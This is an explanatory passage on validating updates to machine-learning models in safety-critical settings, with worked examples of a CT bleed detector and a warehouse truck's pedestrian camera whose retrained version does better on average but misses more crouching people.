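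Suppose a program looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The manufacturer plans to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. It commits to testing each new version on 2,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to releasing it only if it misses at most 5 percent of bleeds overall and in every age group. If a new version misses 3 percent overall but 9 percent among patients over 80, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Training the program to find tumours would be a new use, so it would need its own review.

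Such a plan makes the manufacturer decide what counts as good enough before it has a result to defend. But the plan doesn't show that an update works in a particular hospital, so each hospital still has to test updates on its own patients, as with Epic's sepsis model.

### An update that is better on average

The truck's builder can write its own rules of this kind. Suppose it will accept a new camera model only if the overall miss rate stays below 1 in 1,000 and no row of the use domain gets clearly worse. The supplier then offers a retrained model with a higher average score. The builder runs both versions on 9,000 reference encounters, a third of them with people who are bending, crouching or kneeling. (People lying on the floor have a separate test.)

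| Posture | Share in the warehouse | Reference encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 90% | 6,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Bending, crouching or kneeling | 10% | 3,000 | 2 | 12 |
| Miss rate, weighted by share | | | 0.082% | 0.055% |

The weighted miss rate has fallen by a third, which is consistent with the supplier's score. But the new version misses 11 crouching people the old one found, and finds only one the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good at finding crouching people, a result at least this bad for the new version would occur by chance about once in 300 comparisons.

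Whether the update makes the truck more dangerous depends on the scanner. If the scanner fails for 1 in 10,000 of the people the camera misses, whatever their posture, the update reduces the expected number of collisions in 100 years from 0.6 to 0.4. But racks often hide part of a crouching person from the scanner as well. If the scanner fails for 1 in 2,000 of the crouching people the camera misses, the update raises the expected number from 0.8 to 1.6, above the company's limit of one.

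The builder has never tested the scanner on its own with crouching people, and confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 staged trials. The builder therefore rejects the update, keeps the old version on the truck and asks the supplier for a model trained on more pictures of people crouching. If the supplier withdraws the old version before that model passes, the truck will have to drive slowly wherever people pick goods from low shelves.
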